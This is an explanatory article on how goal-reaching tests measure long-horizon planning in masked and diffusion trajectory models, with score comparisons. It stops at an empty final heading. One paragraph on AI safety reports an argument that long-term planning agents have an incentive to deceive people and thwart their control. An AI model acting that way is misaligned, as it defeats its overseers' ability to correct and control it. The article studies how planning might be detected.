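# Testing long-horizon planning in trajectory models by distance to intermediate goal states

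## What is a trajectory model, and how is it given a goal?

A trajectory model is a neural network trained on long recordings of behaviour, in which a body's states alternate with its actions. After training, the network can fill in missing parts of such a sequence, and when the missing part is the future, its output can steer the body. To test whether a model can plan, researchers put a simulated body in a start state, specify states for it to reach at set later times, and measure how close it comes to each one. This distance is easy to measure, but a small one doesn't show that the model planned ahead, because reacting well at every step can also produce it.

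The Walker, a simulated two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane, is used in many experiments on trajectory models. Its *state* at each time step, $s_t$, is a list of numbers giving the angles of its torso and leg segments, its height and its velocities. The *action*, $a_t$, is a shorter list, with one torque for each hip, knee and ankle. The simulator computes the next state from these two, $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)$, and a run of the simulator produces a *trajectory*, $\tau=(s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots,s_T,a_T)$. A *policy* is any rule for picking the next action. Recorded trajectories often come from a policy that has already been trained. In *Masked Autoencoding for Scalable and Generalizable Decision Making*, for example, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a controller for each task by reinforcement learning and then recorded it with random noise in its actions.

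A *goal state* is a state that the operator tells the model to reach, and its *goal offset* is the number of time steps after the start at which that state occurs in the recorded trajectory. A goal state is a full state, so a goal for the Walker specifies a posture and a set of velocities (for example, left foot forward, torso tipped, moving quickly), which is harder to reach than a location alone.

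### Three ways to train one

An autoregressive model handles a trajectory in temporal order and predicts each item from the items before it, as a GPT-style language model does with words. It factors the probability of a sequence of items as

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i} p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

Training runs recorded trajectories through the network and corrects it wherever its prediction differs from the next recorded state or action. Predicting in time order suits physics, which also runs forwards, but it suits goals poorly. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) explains that if the start and end of a trajectory are both fixed, the next state follows a distribution $p(s_1\mid s_0,s_T)$, which depends on the final state. A strict left-to-right order doesn't allow a prediction to depend on a later state.

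The obvious way to give a model a goal is to supply it as an extra input. Liu and colleagues built two such networks to compare with their own model. Goal-GPT receives the goal and the history so far, while Goal-MLP is a feedforward network that doesn't receive the history. Both learn by behaviour cloning, which means copying the recorded action. Both accept only one goal at a time, so to follow a series of goals, someone has to switch goals at the right moments while the body moves.

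A *masked trajectory model* learns from a fill-in-the-blanks exercise instead. Wu, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Trajectory Models for Prediction, Representation, and Control*, write the exercise as $\hat\tau=h_\theta(\mathrm{Masked}(\tau))$: hide a random subset of the states and actions, and train the network $h_\theta$ to reconstruct the whole trajectory from the rest. Visible items on both sides of a gap feed into the prediction. After training, the choice of what to hide determines the job. Show the actions and hide the later states, and the network predicts where the body will end up. Show two successive states and hide the action between them, and it estimates which torques connect the two. To set a goal, the operator puts in the start state, then a run of masks, then the goal state:

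$$(s_0,\ \_,\ \_,\ \dots,\ \_,\ s_T).$$

The length of the run fixes how many steps the body has. Several goals can go in at once, with masks between them.

The amount hidden in training matters because neighbouring states are so similar that a network can fill small gaps by interpolation. Liu and colleagues therefore hide as much as 95 percent of some sequences. Carroll, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Flexible Inference in Sequential Decision Problems via Bidirectional Transformers*, address a related problem. If every item has the same fixed chance of being hidden, very sparse inputs, such as goal queries, almost never come up. For example, if a snippet has ten states and ten actions, and each has a 50 percent chance of being hidden, two or fewer items stay visible about once in 5,000 snippets. Carroll and colleagues instead draw the hiding probability at random between 0 and 1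 for each snippet, which raises the figure to one in seven. Wu and colleagues also require at least one hidden item to have nothing visible after it, because the only information a moving body can have about its future states is a goal state supplied by the operator.

A diffusion model generates a whole trajectory at once by cleaning up noise. Diffuser, the model of Janner and colleagues, stores a trajectory as an array with one column per time step, and each column holds a state and an action. In training, noise $\epsilon$ corrupts a recorded array to a randomly chosen degree $i$, and the network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to estimate that noise, with the loss

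$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i,i)\rVert^2\right].$$

To generate a trajectory, the program starts with an array of pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the estimated noise. In a single pass, the output at each time step depends mainly on nearby columns, so one pass can do little more than make neighbouring columns consistent. Repeated passes extend this consistency along the array.

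To set a goal, the program overwrites the first state with the actual start and the state in the goal's column with the goal after every pass. The model has to fit the rest of the trajectory to these two states, much as photo-editing software fills a hole in a picture to match the surrounding pixels. The model can be given a new goal without retraining.

None of these methods guarantees that the body will reach the goal. The network can give too little weight to an extra input or a visible state when it makes its predictions. Diffuser's trajectory contains the goal because the program wrote it there, but that doesn't ensure that the torques in the neighbouring columns would move a Walker into that posture. Checking whether the body reaches the goal requires running the actions in the simulator.

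### Open loop and closed loop

A model that outputs a whole sequence of actions can be run in two ways. In *open-loop execution*, the body carries out the entire sequence, and the network never receives the resulting states. In *closed-loop execution*, the body carries out only the first action or the first few, then the network receives the new state and predicts again. Liu and colleagues run their masked model both ways.

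Open loop tolerates less error than closed loop. If the Walker's foot lands slightly early at step three, every later torque was planned for a posture that the Walker no longer has. Open loop can still work over long stretches when the body is simple. Janner and colleagues used Diffuser open loop in mazes where reaching the goal can take hundreds of steps, and it outscored a reference expert on every maze size. The body in those mazes is a point mass, which has no balance to lose. For walking bodies, they executed the first action of each generated trajectory and then generated a new one.

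### Planning and reacting

*Planning* here means using a representation of later states or actions to choose present actions. A *reactive policy* picks each action based on the current state and the goal, without working out later steps. Goal-MLP is the natural example, since it outputs a single action and no later states or actions.

A reactive policy can still look far-sighted, because the recordings it copies reflect the expert's foresight. If the expert shifted its weight before a long stride, a network that copies the expert will do the same without computing the stride that follows. Planners differ in how far ahead they look. The textbook section *1.5 Agent Design Space* calls an agent that looks only one step ahead greedy or myopic, and distinguishes planners that look a fixed number of stages ahead from those that look all the way to a destination, however many steps that takes.

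This sense of planning is looser than some in the literature. Earlier work tended to reserve the word for agents that use an explicit model of their environment, such as MuZero, which uses its model to search through possible futures. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) asked whether an agent with no such model could count as planning, and described one that showed many of the behavioural signs. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent solved considerably more problems when it had extra computation time before its first move. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) doesn't require an explicit model either, but it does require the agent to form plans and evaluate them by their predicted consequences. A masked model that answers a goal query with a single trajectory, without comparing it with others, might not meet that stricter definition, but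 it meets the looser one provided that the later steps influence the first.

That proviso is the difficult part, because a network can output forty future actions without any of them having influenced the first. Under closed-loop execution, the agent uses only the first action and discards the others, so from the outside the model is hard to tell from a reactive policy. When Janner and colleagues used Diffuser only to predict dynamics inside a conventional planning routine, the combination did no better than random. They concluded that Diffuser's success comes from modelling and planning together, not from more accurate open-loop prediction. This result is suggestive, but it covers only one model in one role.

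The difference matters for AI safety because much of the worry about losing control of AI concerns systems that plan far ahead. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control, that testing is unlikely to uncover this in sufficiently capable agents, and that developers should therefore not be permitted to build them. Enforcing such a rule requires a way to tell which systems plan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists executing long-term plans among the capabilities that a loss of control would require, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names autonomous action and planning among those to assess. The same confusion arises with language-model agents, whose long-horizon failures *Why Reasoning Fails to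 Plan* (2026) traces to step-by-step reasoning that is not planning. The Walker does not pose these risks, but it is an easy place to learn whether a score for behaviour can detect the difference.

### The first waypoint queries

Specialised models that take waypoints, meaning goal states along the way, existed before 2022. Carroll and colleagues made early queries of this kind to a general masked model, which they first posted that year under the name FlexiBiT. Their environment was a 4-by-4 grid in which an agent must pick up a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal square. The training trajectories were ten steps long and came from a simulated agent that usually moved in the best direction and sometimes erred. There are about two million ways to hide parts of such a trajectory, so training rarely includes the exact pattern of hidden parts in any given query.

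A waypoint query makes the agent's position visible to the model at chosen future steps. The model then runs closed loop, taking its most probable action each time while the environment supplies the next state. In one example, the waypoints require a move down on the first step, before the agent picks up the key, and the model takes this detour. The model was also queried for states directly. Given the states at steps 0, 3 and 6, with the agent at the door at step 6, it placed the agent at step 5 on the square it had to pass through to reach the door. The network can therefore represent a state between two waypoints, but this alone does not establish that its choice of actions depends on that representation.

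Carroll and colleagues noted that the model's most probable trajectory may miss the waypoints in its input. To address this, they suggested using beam search to keep several candidate trajectories and discard the ones that miss. They did not need it for their gridworld examples.

Later in 2022 the group published a fuller version under a new name, *Uni[MASK]* (Carroll, Paradise and colleagues). It added a maze with a point mass and 200-step trajectories, though the network received only the latest five or ten steps. Lengthening the context from five steps to ten lowered the average reward of a masked model trained only on imitation from 2.66 to 2.47, while a comparable GPT-style model improved from 2.66 to 2.74. The group suspected that the bidirectional architecture was the cause, since similar language models are known to have trouble generating sequences. This is a concern for an approach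 whose appeal is filling long gaps, but the result comes from imitation, not goal queries.

In the maze, they scored imitation and the pursuit of a requested reward, but not waypoints. Their main measure for the gridworld was validation loss, which reflects how well the network predicts the states and actions in held-out recordings. A network can predict most recorded actions correctly and still miss a waypoint. In concurrent work, Liu and colleagues ran the predicted actions on simulated bodies and measured the distance to each goal.

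## How is the multi-goal test run, step by step?

Liu and colleagues' hardest test gives their masked model, MaskDP (masked decision prediction), five goal states at once. Tang, Xie and colleagues later built a second masked model, CurrMask, on the MaskDP code and gave it a similar test with four goals, described in *Learning Versatile Skills with Curriculum Masking* (2024). CurrMask differs mainly in its training, which hides whole blocks of neighbouring states and actions and adjusts the block size as the model learns. The two tests follow the same procedure but differ in details that affect the score, and neither paper describes all of these details.

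Both tests use simulated bodies from the public collection introduced in *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018). Liu and colleagues use the Walker, the Cheetah (a two-legged runner) and the four-legged Quadruped. Tang and colleagues use the Walker, the Quadruped and Jaco, a robot arm that reaches for targets. Each task in the collection pairs a body with a reward. "Walker run", for example, rewards the Walker for forward speed. The goal test ignores these rewards, so a task's name only indicates what the controller that produced the recordings had learned to do. The goals for Walker run are therefore mostly postures from the middle of a run.

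### Choosing a start and goals

The tester first sets aside trajectories that the model has not trained on. For each task, Liu and colleagues recorded about 4,000 episodes of their trained controller to train the model, then recorded test episodes from the same controller with different random seeds. (A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, so changing it changes the program's random choices.) The test trajectories still show the same controller moving the same body in the same style as the training trajectories.

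Tang and colleagues' recordings are messier. They kept what their controllers did during training, 12 million steps for each body, and collected the test trajectories in the same way with other seeds. Some of their goals are probably postures of a Walker about to fall over. The two sets of goals are therefore hard to compare, even when the body and task have the same name. Liu and colleagues also trained MaskDP on noisy recordings of this kind and tested it on goals from the near-expert ones.

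Next, the program picks a random point in a test trajectory as the start and takes some later states as goals. Liu and colleagues draw five goal offsets at random, from 12 to 59 steps. Tang and colleagues cut out a 100-step segment and always use the states at steps 20, 40, 60 and 80.

Taking the start and the goals from one trajectory guarantees that the body can reach the goals in the time available, because it has already done so. If the tester instead invented a posture for the Walker to reach in 15 steps, a large distance might mean only that no sequence of torques could get it there. A perfect score of zero distance at every goal is also possible, because the body passes through every goal if the program restores the start exactly and repeats the recorded actions.

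To restore the start, the program has to restore the simulator's underlying positions and velocities. Copying in the model's input isn't enough, because that input can include values the simulator has to compute. The Quadruped's standard state, for example, includes force readings at its feet, which the simulator works out from its posture and contact with the ground.

### Showing the model its goals

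Suppose that the five offsets are 14, 23, 31, 44 and 58. The model receives

$$(s_0,\ \_,\dots,\_,\ g_1,\ \_,\dots,\_,\ g_2,\ \_,\dots,\_,\ g_3,\ \_,\dots,\_,\ g_4,\ \_,\dots,\_,\ g_5),$$

where $g_1$ stands in the place of the state at step 14, $g_2$ in the place of the state at step 23, and so on. Every action is hidden. MaskDP handles this input in two stages. An encoder processes only the six visible states, and then a decoder receives the result together with the masks and fills in all the missing states and actions.

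The MaskDP test leaves six states visible in a sequence of 59 states and 59 actions. This hides about 95 percent of the sequence, the highest proportion used in MaskDP's training. The CurrMask test leaves five states visible in a sequence of 100 states and 100 actions, which hides 97.5 percent, although CurrMask's training also hid at most 95 percent.

Sequence length also matters. Both models trained on 64-step stretches. A MaskDP test fits this window exactly, since the latest possible goal is at step 59 and the model gets five extra steps to reach it, but the 100-step segments of Tang and colleagues do not fit. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the model to continue a movement for up to 120 steps, and they handled the extra length by compressing the labels that mark each item's position in time. Compressing 100 steps into 64 would give a goal at step 80 the label that belonged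 to step 51 in training, and neighbouring states would appear to be 0.64 steps apart. Liu and colleagues saw some bad behaviour at the start of long runs, which they attributed to the masking ratio there. Tang and colleagues probably inherited the compression along with the code, though their paper does not mention it. If they did, a poor result at step 80 might partly reflect the unfamiliar labels and not a failure to look 80 steps ahead.

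Liu and colleagues don't give the exact steps at which they switch goals for Goal-GPT and Goal-MLP, which accept one goal at a time. When they feed MaskDP one goal at a time for comparison, they switch when the current goal's step budget runs out. If the same rule applies to Goal-MLP, then in the example above its input remains the first goal until step 19, even if it reached that goal at step 14, whereas MaskDP can use those five steps to move towards the second. The masks also show MaskDP how many steps it has, but the inputs that Liu and colleagues describe for Goal-MLP are only the current state and the goal, so it can't distinguish a goal due in three steps from one due in thirty.

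### Running the actions

Liu and colleagues report results for both open-loop and closed-loop execution. In a closed-loop run, MaskDP fills in the sequence again after every action, so a run of 60 steps takes 60 predictions. They don't explain what happens to a goal once its time has passed. The program could delete it or leave it in the input as a record of where the body should have been.

The extra steps could go before or after the goal. Suppose a single goal has an offset of 17 and the budget is 20. The tester could put the goal in position 17 and add three masks after it. The model would then plan to reach the goal on time, and the body could drift closer or further away during the last three steps. Or the tester could put the goal in position 20, so that the model plans to reach it three steps later than the recorded body did. Liu and colleagues describe providing goals "at specific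 time budgets", which sounds like the second arrangement, but they don't say so outright. The choice could easily change how the body moves, since a runner with three spare steps before a goal needs a slightly different stride.

In CurrMask's published input pattern, masks follow each goal shown, and the run continues past step 80 to the end of the segment, so the model has no goal ahead of it in those last steps. Tang and colleagues write that they set the simulator to the start state and perform the predicted actions, which suggests open-loop execution, but they don't say whether the model receives the resulting states along the way. This matters when comparing their results with MaskDP's, because open-loop execution tolerates less error.

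### From states to a score

After the run, the program has a list of the states that the body visited. For each goal it computes the closest-state distance, which is the smallest straight-line distance between the goal and any state visited within that goal's step budget:

$$d_i=\min_{0\le t\le B_i}\ \lVert s_t-g_i\rVert_2 .$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ of the run, $g_i$ is the $i$-th goal and $B_i$ is its step budget. The double bars with the subscript 2 stand for the L2 norm: subtract the two lists of numbers entry by entry, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. With $K$ goals, the score for the run is the mean,

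$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} d_i ,$$

and the tester averages this over many runs. Lower is better.

Taking the minimum makes the measure lenient about time. A body gets full credit for reaching a goal ten steps early, or late but within the budget. The order of the goals doesn't matter either, because every minimum starts from the beginning of the run. The body could pass through the third goal before the first without penalty. It also needn't stay at a goal, since a single close step is enough.

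The formula above starts at $t=0$, which is a guess. Liu and colleagues measure the distance to the "closest rollout state", which may or may not include the starting state. If it does, the measured distance can never exceed the distance from the start to the goal, however badly the model behaves. A Walker that topples over at once would get the same score as one that stood still. This probably makes little difference for running tasks, but it could hide many failures in Walker stand, where the start and the goals tend to be similar upright postures. Liu and colleagues have released their evaluation scripts and test data, so anyone who reruns the test can check whether the starting state is included.

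Averaging also hides whether a model gets worse at reaching later goals, which matters in a test of long-range planning. A model that comes very close to the goal at step 20 but is far from the one at step 80 can have the same average as a model that does moderately well throughout. For MaskDP models trained on several tasks, Liu and colleagues report the distance to each of the five goals separately, which shows whether it grows from the first to the last. Tang and colleagues report only the average over all four goals.

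### The two protocols compared

Liu and colleagues also run a simpler version with a single goal, 15 to 19 steps ahead. (Later tests often keep the single goal but replace the distance with a success rate.)

| | Liu and colleagues, one goal | Liu and colleagues, five goals | Tang and colleagues, four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal offsets | Random, 15 to 19 | Random, 12 to 59 | 20, 40, 60 and 80 |
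| Step budget | Offset plus 3 | Offset plus 5 | "Time budget" in the main text, whole run in the appendix |
| Runs per seed | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Seeds | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Distances behind each average | 900 | 1,500 | 8,000 |
| Source of the goals | Trained controllers with added noise | Trained controllers with added noise | Controllers at all stages of learning |
| Execution | Open and closed loop | Open and closed loop | Not stated |

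Each CurrMask average comes from 8,000 distances, but whether that makes it much more reliable than a MaskDP average depends on what a seed changes. Tang and colleagues use 20 seeds for this test and 10 for another test that also needs no further training. The different counts suggest that a seed selects the test segments and that they did not train 20 separate networks. Liu and colleagues likewise list their three seeds among the evaluation settings. If so, the error margins in both papers reflect how much the score varies with the choice of segments, not how much it would vary if the same model were retrained from scratch. The variation from retraining matters most when two models have similar scores.

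### How the budget changes the score

The step budget looks like a technicality, but it can change the score without any change in behaviour. Take an imaginary body whose state is just two numbers, and a goal state of $(2, 0)$ with an offset of 20. At step 20 the body is at $(1.6, 0.3)$, and at step 23 it is at $(1.9, 0.3)$. Assume that it is further away at every other step up to 25. With a budget of 20 steps, the closest-state distance is

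$$\sqrt{(1.6-2)^2+(0.3-0)^2}=\sqrt{0.16+0.09}=0.50 .$$

With a budget of 25 steps, the state at step 23 counts as well, and the distance becomes

$$\sqrt{(1.9-2)^2+(0.3-0)^2}=\sqrt{0.01+0.09}\approx 0.32 .$$

The score has improved by more than a third, though the model and its actions are the same. A longer budget can't increase the distance, because it only adds states to choose from. Scores from tests with different budgets therefore can't be compared directly, since a longer budget tends to give a better score.

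Allowing a few extra steps is useful because a Walker that takes the right stride one step late would otherwise score worse than its movement deserves. But a fixed allowance gives proportionally more time for earlier goals. Five extra steps add 42 percent to the time available for a goal at step 12 and only 8 percent for one at step 59.

In the CurrMask test, the allowance may be far larger. The main text of Tang and colleagues' paper describes the closest state "within the given time budget" but doesn't give the budget. If each goal's budget is simply its offset, the four budgets are 20, 40, 60 and 80 steps, with nothing extra. The appendix instead takes the closest state "within the rollout length", meaning anywhere in the run, so every goal gets about 100 steps. The two descriptions agree if the time budget is the whole run. That seems the more likely reading, since the appendix sets out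 the procedure and mentions no separate limit for each goal.

On that reading, the goal at step 20 gets about 80 extra steps and the goal at step 80 gets about 20. If the imaginary body passes through $(2, 0.1)$ at step 70, its distance to the goal due at step 20 falls to 0.10, even though it gets there 50 steps late. Comparisons between models in the same paper may still be fair, since every model gets the same allowance, but the distances no longer measure whether the body was in the right state at roughly the right time.

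### What the state contains

Every distance also depends on which numbers make up the state, and the state sizes in Liu and colleagues' paper are puzzling. The paper lists 79 numbers for the Quadruped, 18 for the Walker and 24 for the Cheetah, but *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) gives the standard sizes as 78, 24 and 17. The Cheetah's 17 numbers are positions and velocities, and the Quadruped's 78 cover its joints, the motion of its torso, and inertial and force readings.

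It seems likely that the MaskDP paper's table, which gives the Walker 18 numbers and the Cheetah 24, has the two the wrong way round. Liu and colleagues could instead have used the raw physical quantities, which would explain the Walker's 18. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists 18 of these for the Walker: the torso's horizontal position, height and angle, the angles of six joints, and a velocity for each of the nine. But the Cheetah also has 18 physical quantities, so this wouldn't explain its 24. If the table does have the two swapped, the Walker has its standard 24 numbers, and the Cheetah and the Quadruped each have one more than the standard. The Cheetah's horizontal position is an obvious candidate for its extra number, because it is the only one of the 18 quantities that the standard state leaves out. This is inferred from the sizes alone. Liu and colleagues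 took their environments from ExoRL, an earlier project on collecting exploratory data, and running that code would show what the extra number is.

Whether the state includes horizontal position affects what counts as reaching a goal. Suppose a Cheetah matches the posture and velocities of a goal state perfectly, but two metres short of where the recorded Cheetah was. The distance to the goal is 2 if the state includes horizontal position and 0 if it doesn't. Without horizontal position, a Cheetah running with a steady gait returns to nearly the same state with every stride, so a budget of 100 steps might give it several chances to reach the same goal.

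## What have trajectory models scored?

Two papers have published scores on the multi-goal test. Liu and colleagues reported MaskDP's scores in 2022, and Tang and colleagues reported CurrMask's in 2024. Both models are small, with five layers each, and take less than a working day to train on a single GPU. Their scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a larger model would do today, but they do show which differences between models the test can detect.

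### MaskDP against two baselines

Liu and colleagues compared MaskDP with Goal-MLP and Goal-GPT, which both take one goal at a time. Of the two, only Goal-GPT receives the history of the run.

The two baselines also train differently. Goal-MLP trains on two random states from a stretch of recording. The later state is the goal, and the network learns to output the action recorded at the earlier one. Goal-GPT's goal is always the last state of the stretch, and the network learns to output every action on the way there.

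The table gives the average distance to the first goal and then to the fifth, for models trained on all of a body's tasks together. If the program draws the goal offsets uniformly at random between 12 and 59, the first goal comes about 19 steps after the start on average, and the fifth about 52.

| Task | Goal-MLP | Goal-GPT | MaskDP, open loop | MaskDP, closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | 1.381 → 3.375 | 2.342 → 4.623 | 0.995 → 2.769 | 0.738 → 2.716 |
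| Cheetah run backward | 1.356 → 2.737 | 2.829 → 4.070 | 0.811 → 2.244 | 0.647 → 1.981 |
| Walker run | 7.562 → 8.563 | 7.588 → 8.567 | 5.981 → 8.955 | 4.032 → 5.338 |
| Walker walk | 5.238 → 6.876 | 5.481 → 8.334 | 4.256 → 7.231 | 2.721 → 3.664 |
| Walker stand | 4.295 → 3.930 | 4.483 → 3.775 | 2.998 → 2.539 | 2.293 → 2.009 |
| Quadruped run | 15.644 → 18.749 | 15.925 → 19.083 | 10.396 → 13.057 | 10.213 → 12.162 |
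| Quadruped walk | 21.963 → 23.772 | 22.114 → 24.152 | 13.413 → 15.275 | 12.990 → 15.240 |

Closed-loop MaskDP beats Goal-MLP at all five goals in all seven tasks. Its average distance to the five goals is 29 percent smaller on Cheetah run and 50 percent smaller on Walker stand, and the other tasks fall in between. Most of these gaps are much larger than the variation between the three seeds. One exception is the fifth goal on Cheetah run, where MaskDP scores 2.716 (standard deviation 0.335) and Goal-MLP scores 3.375 (standard deviation 0.456), so their one-standard-deviation ranges overlap.

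How much the distance grows from the first goal to the fifth depends heavily on the body. For closed-loop MaskDP, the distance nearly quadruples on Cheetah run and triples on Cheetah run backward. It grows by about a third when the Walker runs or walks and by less than a fifth for the Quadruped. On Walker stand it shrinks slightly, probably because the goals are so alike that errors barely accumulate.

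The Cheetah's distance may rise steeply simply because its state includes horizontal position. If so, a Cheetah that runs slightly too slowly falls further behind the recorded one with every step, and its distance grows even if its posture is good.

MaskDP's lead over Goal-MLP, by contrast, hardly grows. On Cheetah run it is 0.64 at the first goal and 0.66 at the fifth. On every task, the lead at the fifth goal is within 30 percent of the lead at the first. So whatever causes this lead already has an effect in about the first 20 steps, before Goal-MLP has to change goals. Part of the lead could come from MaskDP receiving the later goals from the start, which improves its scores.

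Open-loop MaskDP gets closer to the goal than Goal-MLP in 30 of the 35 comparisons (seven tasks with five goals each), even though it receives no states after the start and Goal-MLP receives every new one. All five exceptions are on Walker run and Walker walk. MaskDP also gains most from closed-loop execution on these two tasks, where its average distance falls by 40 percent on Walker run and by half on Walker walk. The reduction is 3 percent or less on Cheetah run and both Quadruped tasks. A Walker in motion is always close to falling over, so it probably needs the corrections more than the other two bodies do.

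Goal-GPT receives more information than Goal-MLP but does worse in 29 of the 35 comparisons. The change of goals may be part of the reason. In training, Goal-GPT's history always leads towards a single goal, but after a switch in the test, the history shows a body heading for a goal other than the current one. The switch can't fully explain the gap, because Goal-GPT is already behind at the first goal on all seven tasks.

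Goal-GPT's training may explain the rest. The goal is always at the end of a training stretch, so the first state is always a whole stretch away from it. If every stretch had the full 64 steps, Goal-GPT was never trained to start towards a goal 19 steps away. Liu and colleagues write that their baselines learn to reach goals at various distances. This is true of Goal-GPT in the middle of a stretch, but perhaps not at the start. A weak score for Goal-GPT is therefore not good evidence against autoregressive models in general.

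With noisier training recordings and the same near-expert goals, MaskDP still led on all three bodies, by more than it had with the clean data. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the baselines' use of behaviour cloning, which depends heavily on the quality of the recordings. This explanation seems incomplete, since MaskDP also learns to reproduce recorded actions. MaskDP may have done better because it has to reconstruct states as well, and clumsy recordings contain as much information about physics as skilful ones.

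Size also helped MaskDP. When both were trained on mixed-quality data, a five-layer version came closer to its goals than a three-layer version, and it still did after further training on near-expert recordings. Goal-GPT gained little from the extra layers. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that MaskDP could score better than it did.

### Why MaskDP mixes its mask ratios

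Liu and colleagues attribute much of their model's performance to how they hide data in training. For each batch, they draw a mask ratio (the share of states and actions to hide) from a set ranging from 15 to 95 percent. Training on this mixture worked better than training at any of the fixed ratios they tested. Among those, 50 percent did reasonably well, 95 percent generally did not, and 15 percent, the usual choice for language models, did much worse than the others.

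The poor result from training with 95 percent of the sequence hidden is surprising, because the test hides about the same share. A 64-step stretch with 95 percent hidden leaves about three states visible, and only about one such stretch in eleven has two of them next to each other. The poor result may therefore come from training inputs that rarely show what a single action does to a body, so that the network has to learn the physics almost entirely from states many steps apart.

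At 15 percent, the problem is the reverse. About 72 percent of hidden actions have a visible state on both sides, so the network is often trained to work out which torques connect two neighbouring states. But it is almost never trained to fill the long gaps that make up the goal test. The mixture trains it to do both. This interpretation goes slightly beyond Liu and colleagues, who argue mainly that plans of different lengths hide different shares of a sequence and that training should cover the whole range.

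### Blocks and a bandit

Tang and colleagues thought that mixed masking ratios left a problem unsolved. MaskDP hides each state and action independently, so many hidden items have a visible neighbour. When 55 percent of states are hidden, a hidden state has at least one visible state next to it about 70 percent of the time. The network can copy that neighbour, or average the two if both are visible, and greatly reduce its training loss without learning how a stride develops over a second.

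They addressed this by hiding neighbouring items together, in blocks of up to 20. In their example, a block of three covers an action, the next state and the next action. Counted this way, a block of 20 covers ten time steps, and a state in the middle has no visible neighbour for the model to copy. Ten steps is only half the gap between goals in their test, although two adjacent blocks can hide a longer stretch.

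Twenty block sizes and five mask ratios give 100 masking schemes. Tang and colleagues treated the choice of which scheme to use when as a bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide the coins between trying new machines and playing the ones that have paid well. Here each masking scheme is a machine, and the payout is how much the network improves after training with it.

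The program makes a new choice every 100 training steps. It measures the average reconstruction loss over held-out recordings and compares it with the loss 100 steps earlier. It then converts the improvement into a reward $r$ between $-1$ and $1$ by comparing it with past improvements, which matters because the loss falls quickly at first and slowly later on. If the last choice was scheme $k$, its weight changes to

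$$w_k' = w_k\exp\left(\frac{\gamma\, r}{K\,\pi_k}\right),$$

where $K=100$ is the number of schemes, $\gamma=0.1$ sets the speed of adjustment and $\pi_k$ was the probability of choosing scheme $k$. Dividing by $\pi_k$ makes up for the fact that an unlikely scheme gets few chances to raise its weight. The new probabilities are

$$\pi_i=(1-\varepsilon)\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}+\frac{\varepsilon}{K},$$

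with $\varepsilon=0.2$, so every scheme keeps at least a 0.2 percent chance. At the start all the probabilities are 1 percent, and the highest possible reward raises a scheme's weight by about 10.5 percent.

This bandit has little information for choosing a scheme. Training lasts 300,000 steps, which allows 3,000 choices, or an average of 30 per scheme. The reward measures only how well the network reconstructs recordings, not how well it reaches goals.

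The program chose larger blocks more often as training went on, but the average mask ratio only fell from 55 percent to 54. Choosing evenly among the five ratios would also give an average of 55 percent. So if the bandit helped, it was probably through the block sizes.

### CurrMask's scores

Tang and colleagues compared CurrMask with six other models. In their results, "MaskDP" is a model they trained on their own data using MaskDP's masking scheme. "MTM" uses the same network as the rest, with the masking scheme of Wu and colleagues, which always hides a stretch at the end of the sequence. Wu and colleagues did not study goal reaching, so this comparison doesn't test their system on the tasks they designed it for.

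The table below gives the average distance to the four goals.

| Task | CurrMask | MaskDP | MTM | Goal-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker stand | 4.85 ± 0.47 | 4.85 ± 0.48 | 6.05 ± 0.61 | 7.47 ± 0.74 |
| Walker walk | 9.90 ± 0.27 | 10.10 ± 0.27 | 12.20 ± 0.41 | 15.15 ± 0.41 |
| Walker run | 15.31 ± 0.49 | 15.52 ± 0.39 | 17.92 ± 0.55 | 21.04 ± 0.60 |
| Quadruped walk | 20.47 ± 0.71 | 20.71 ± 0.69 | 23.93 ± 0.70 | 27.36 ± 0.77 |
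| Quadruped run | 21.39 ± 0.67 | 21.62 ± 0.79 | 25.09 ± 0.80 | 28.76 ± 0.90 |
| Jaco, bottom left | 1.39 ± 0.05 | 1.42 ± 0.05 | 2.38 ± 0.08 | 3.34 ± 0.10 |
| Jaco, bottom right | 1.38 ± 0.04 | 1.42 ± 0.05 | 2.42 ± 0.10 | 3.58 ± 0.11 |
| Jaco, top left | 1.33 ± 0.05 | 1.39 ± 0.06 | 2.35 ± 0.07 | 3.26 ± 0.15 |
| Jaco, top right | 1.34 ± 0.07 | 1.40 ± 0.06 | 2.30 ± 0.10 | 3.50 ± 0.11 |
| Published average | 8.60 | 8.71 | 10.59 | 12.61 |

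The nine MTM scores average 10.52, so the published average of 10.59 is probably a mistake. The difference doesn't change the ranking. Each average is only a rough summary, because the Quadruped's two tasks account for about half of it.

Goal-GPT and MTM are clearly worse than CurrMask and MaskDP on every task. CurrMask and MaskDP are nearly tied. CurrMask's average is just over 1 percent lower, and the gap between them on each task is no larger than the ± range that Tang and colleagues give for MaskDP. On Walker walk, for example, the gap is 0.20 and the range is 0.27.

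Whether a gap this small is real depends partly on what the ranges represent. If they are standard errors, the gap on any one task could easily be chance. If they are standard deviations across the 20 seeds, the averages are more than four times as precise as the ranges suggest, and some of the gaps for the Jaco arm would be hard to explain by the choice of test segments.

CurrMask is ahead on eight tasks and level on the ninth, but all the tasks for one body share a single trained network, so there are only three separate pairs of networks to compare. These particular CurrMask networks may be very slightly better at this test, but the results don't establish that the training method is better.

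MaskDP's scores here are also very different from those in the original paper. On Walker run, its distance averages 15.52, whereas Liu and colleagues measured about 4.7 in closed loop and 7.8 in open loop. The two papers' distances cannot be compared because their recordings and goals differ too much.

### How well does the test separate models?

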